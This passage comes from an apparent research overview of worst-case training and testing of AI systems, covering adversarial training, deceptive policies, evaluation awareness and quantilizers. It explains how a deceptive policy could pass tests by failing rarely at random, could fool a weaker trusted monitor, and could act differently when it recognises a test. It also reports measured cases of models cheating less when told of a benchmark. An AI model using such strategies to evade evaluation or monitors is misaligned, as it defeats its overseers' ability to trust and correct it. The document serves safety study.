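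Hubinger develops Christiano's proposal to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary describes a class of inputs, called a pseudo-input, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a specific input on which the model fails. An overseer then estimates the probability that such an input will occur in deployment and the probability that the model will behave unacceptably if it does. Training penalises the model according to the product of the two, which is 10 percent if the estimates are 20 and 50 percent. Unlike DRO, this method doesn't treat every permitted shift as certain to happen. The overseer gives far-fetched situations a low probability, so the designer doesn't need a radius to exclude them.

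The difficulty is now in estimating the second probability. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write, so the estimate has to come from the model's internals. Hubinger considers the most critical condition to be that some competitive model exists whose good behaviour an overseer could verify in this way. Without such a method of inspection, he thinks the approach is unlikely to work. Methods for estimating rare failures from activations are a step in this direction, but they are still far from producing such an estimate for a large model.

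### A policy that fails at random

Suppose a deceptive policy can't distinguish tests from real use at all. It could still fail at random, at a rate low enough to pass the tests. If it fails on average once in 10N uses, it passes N independent trials with probability

(1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

It has about a 63 percent chance (1 − e^(−1)) of failing at least once in the next 10N uses. The Alignment Research Center notes that this can work because a system usually spends more time in use than in training.

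With N = 3 million, the true rate is one in 30 million, so the certificate of at most one in a million is correct. All three premises of the safety argument can also hold. If each failure has a loss of 50, the expected loss per use is about 0.0000017, but the expected total over 30 million uses is 50, the loss from one severe failure. An operator who can't tolerate a single failure has to bound the total loss over the life of the system, not the average per use.

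The worst case for a system that passes N trials and is then used M times is the failure rate that makes passing every trial and then failing in use most likely. At that rate, a system that has passed has an M/(N + M) chance of failing at least once in use. This is 91 percent for ten uses per trial, 50 percent for one use per trial, and 1 percent for one use per hundred trials. Hubinger's simple model of accidental failures gives nearly the same result. It assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before the trials, which makes the chance of a failure in use M/(N + M + 1). He calls that assumption conservative, since most systems probably fail less often than it implies.

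Keeping the number of high-stakes uses well below the number of trials reduces the risk, but this is hard for a commercial product. It also helps if the operator can recover from a first failure, provided they notice it and stop or correct the system before the next. In the 10N example, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent, of at least two 26 percent, and of at least three 8 percent.

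### Which worst cases to take seriously

Christiano distinguishes benign from malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, perhaps in a way that an attacker can exploit. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. He thinks that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, and that malign failures are less likely and may be avoidable.

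Christiano is optimistic partly because training makes a network competent only in the parts that do something on the training data. A malign failure requires competence, so it should rely on parts that also run during training, where inspection might reveal them. He calls this argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. It also doesn't cover a benign failure that happens to be catastrophic, such as a confused agent deleting a hospital's records.

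A related distinction is between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting low-stakes if no single action is catastrophic, so good average performance is enough. In a high-stakes setting, developers have to avoid the worst failures. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler traces this division largely to Christiano and describes the other half of alignment as the difficulty of judging whether an action was good at all. The robust argument covers low-stakes settings better on both counts, because it bounds an average and takes the judge's grades as given.

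Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates two reasons for pessimism that people often confuse. Something may be optimising against you, or you may be drawing from a space of mostly bad options. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 equally common harmful plans. If a system picks one of these plans at random, the filter stops it 99 percent of the time. But a system that looks for a plan that gets through will use the remaining one, so the filter achieves almost nothing against it.

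Shlegeris applies both ideas to AI training. A misaligned system may optimise against its overseers, so removing some of its strategies isn't much progress. The training algorithm, however, isn't optimising for a misaligned system. If half of the policies it might find are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is about half, however dangerous the others are. A developer can therefore treat the chance of getting a deceptive policy as an ordinary frequency, but needs a worst-case analysis of how such a policy would behave. The possibility that some deceptive policy could survive a training method isn't enough reason to reject the method. Nobody knows the frequencies, though, so developers can't use this distinction to judge how worried to be.

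He also gives a reason for worst-case assumptions that doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message because a method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones. DRO has the same advantage, but only for conditions milder than the worst case in its uncertainty set.

The Alignment Research Center replies to the pessimists that a deceptive policy will probably make mistakes. Suppose it mistakes one test in a million for real use, and acts catastrophically in one in a thousand of the cases it considers real. Its catastrophe rate in tests is then one in a billion. Three million tests would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of catching a catastrophic action, but a sufficiently sensitive estimate of tail risk could still distinguish the policy from a benign one. The center argues that a benign system's rate should be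 far lower because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident.

The reply depends on a detector that recognises catastrophic actions. The center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model with more time to examine each action. If the detector raises a false alarm on one benign action in a million, false alarms outnumber the signal in the example by a thousand to one, and the two systems look the same. If the stronger model knows which catastrophic actions the detector can never recognise, the deceptive policy can appear benign. The center also concedes that a policy may foresee an input that its testers can't, in which case an estimate for the testers' distribution misses it. The center hopes to build estimates that use everything the AI system knows about future inputs, but this is still a research goal.

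### Models that recognise tests

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) states the problem using a variable O, which is 1 when evaluators are observing the system and 0 otherwise. A system whose goal has drifted from the intended one behaves the same way for both values of O, while a deceptive system changes its behaviour. Evaluators only see behaviour when O = 1, and the two systems can look alike in that case.

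In DRO terms, O is a feature of the input. Every test has O = 1, so deployment with O = 0 lies outside every KL and chi-squared ball around the test data. But a deceptive policy can't observe O directly and has to infer it from clues. The important quantity is how often it infers O correctly.

Measurements from late 2026 suggest that current models often recognise when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models on a safety test and in similar real coding tasks. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. Cases without such a mention therefore made up at least 16.3 percent of the tests and at most 95.4 percent of real use, so they were at most 5.9 times as common in real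 use as in the tests. If models recognised a test only when they mentioned it, CVaR at a tail fraction of 17 percent would cover that shift. If they recognised 99.9 percent of tests, the ratio could approach 1,000, and the tail fraction would have to be about 0.1 percent.

This calculation is too optimistic when a model recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of the six models it studied. At the best layer, the classifier scored a random evaluation prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This signal is modest and doesn't prove that the models act on it. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment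 of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. All six models in the OpenAI study did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. The test measured whether they respected warnings. The model succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where it correctly guessed this, but in only 22.8 percent of those where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real cases, but the result shows that an evaluator can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

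Two analyses of Anthropic's models from November 2026 point to an increase in evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the writer cheema cites Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The share was 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The writer objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

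peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such effect. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task designed to tempt it in 34 percent of runs, and in 7 percent when the prompt announced a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and the post calls it very tentative. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports more generally that some models follow rules less often when told that nobody is monitoring them.

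Comparisons of test recognition between models need particular care. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.25 percent of the variance in measured recognition came from which model had generated the deployment transcripts, enough to change the models' ranking. A question that detected recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

### Limiting how far the agent departs from safe behaviour

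A different approach applies the density-ratio cap to the agent's own actions instead of its inputs. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper on "quantilizers" for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected value of any hidden, nonnegative cost also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of q = 10 percent, where the expected cost rises at most tenfold.

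The mathematics is the same as for CVaR but with the roles exchanged, because the agent is now subject to the cap and the hidden cost can be anything. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and only the plan with the highest apparent utility has a hidden cost, which is 1,000.

| Agent | Chance of picking the harmful plan | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the base distribution | 0.1% | 1 |
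| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Picks the best plan | 100% | 1,000 |

*when to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on the density ratio, no strategy achieves a higher apparent utility than quantilization. A strategy that puts more weight on an action than the limit allows is vulnerable to a hidden cost on that action. Penalizing unusual actions and then picking the action with the highest net utility doesn't solve this, because the agent still puts all its weight on one action.

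The guarantee holds only if hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden loss of 1,000, so the effects average zero across the base actions. A quantilizer with q = 50 percent might pick only from the harmful half and lose 1,000 on average. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation still bounds the expected loss. If hidden losses have a known and tolerable limit, picking the best action may be preferable.

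Quantilizers also do badly when the agent acts repeatedly, because the caps multiply across steps, as they do in nested CVaR. A designer could apply the cap to whole plans instead, but would then have to rank and sample them.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses related limits to study how to choose among a language model's sampled answers with an imperfect reward model. With a chi-squared penalty of strength β, the density ratio between the selected answers and the original model is at most about the largest reward divided by β. With a KL penalty, the density ratio can grow exponentially in the largest reward divided by β. If the largest reward is 10 times β, the limits are roughly 10 and 22,000, so the chi-squared penalty behaves much more like a quantilizer.

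*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested both penalties in five environments where an agent could exploit a faulty reward, and chi-squared often did better than KL. Penalizing changes from the base policy in how often the agent reached each state and took each action there consistently worked better than penalizing only changes in how it chose actions in each state. When the agent managed a patient's glucose, this kept glucose levels close to those under the base policy. Otherwise, small changes in individual actions could have added up to a dangerous change in the patient's condition.

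These limits can reduce the damage from a faulty reward, but they don't correct faults in the base distribution. If the base is a language model with a hidden trigger, its expected harm in real use includes the harm done when the trigger appears, which tests without the trigger don't measure. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent guarantees only that its expected harm is at most ten times the base model's, so the size of that bound is also unknown.
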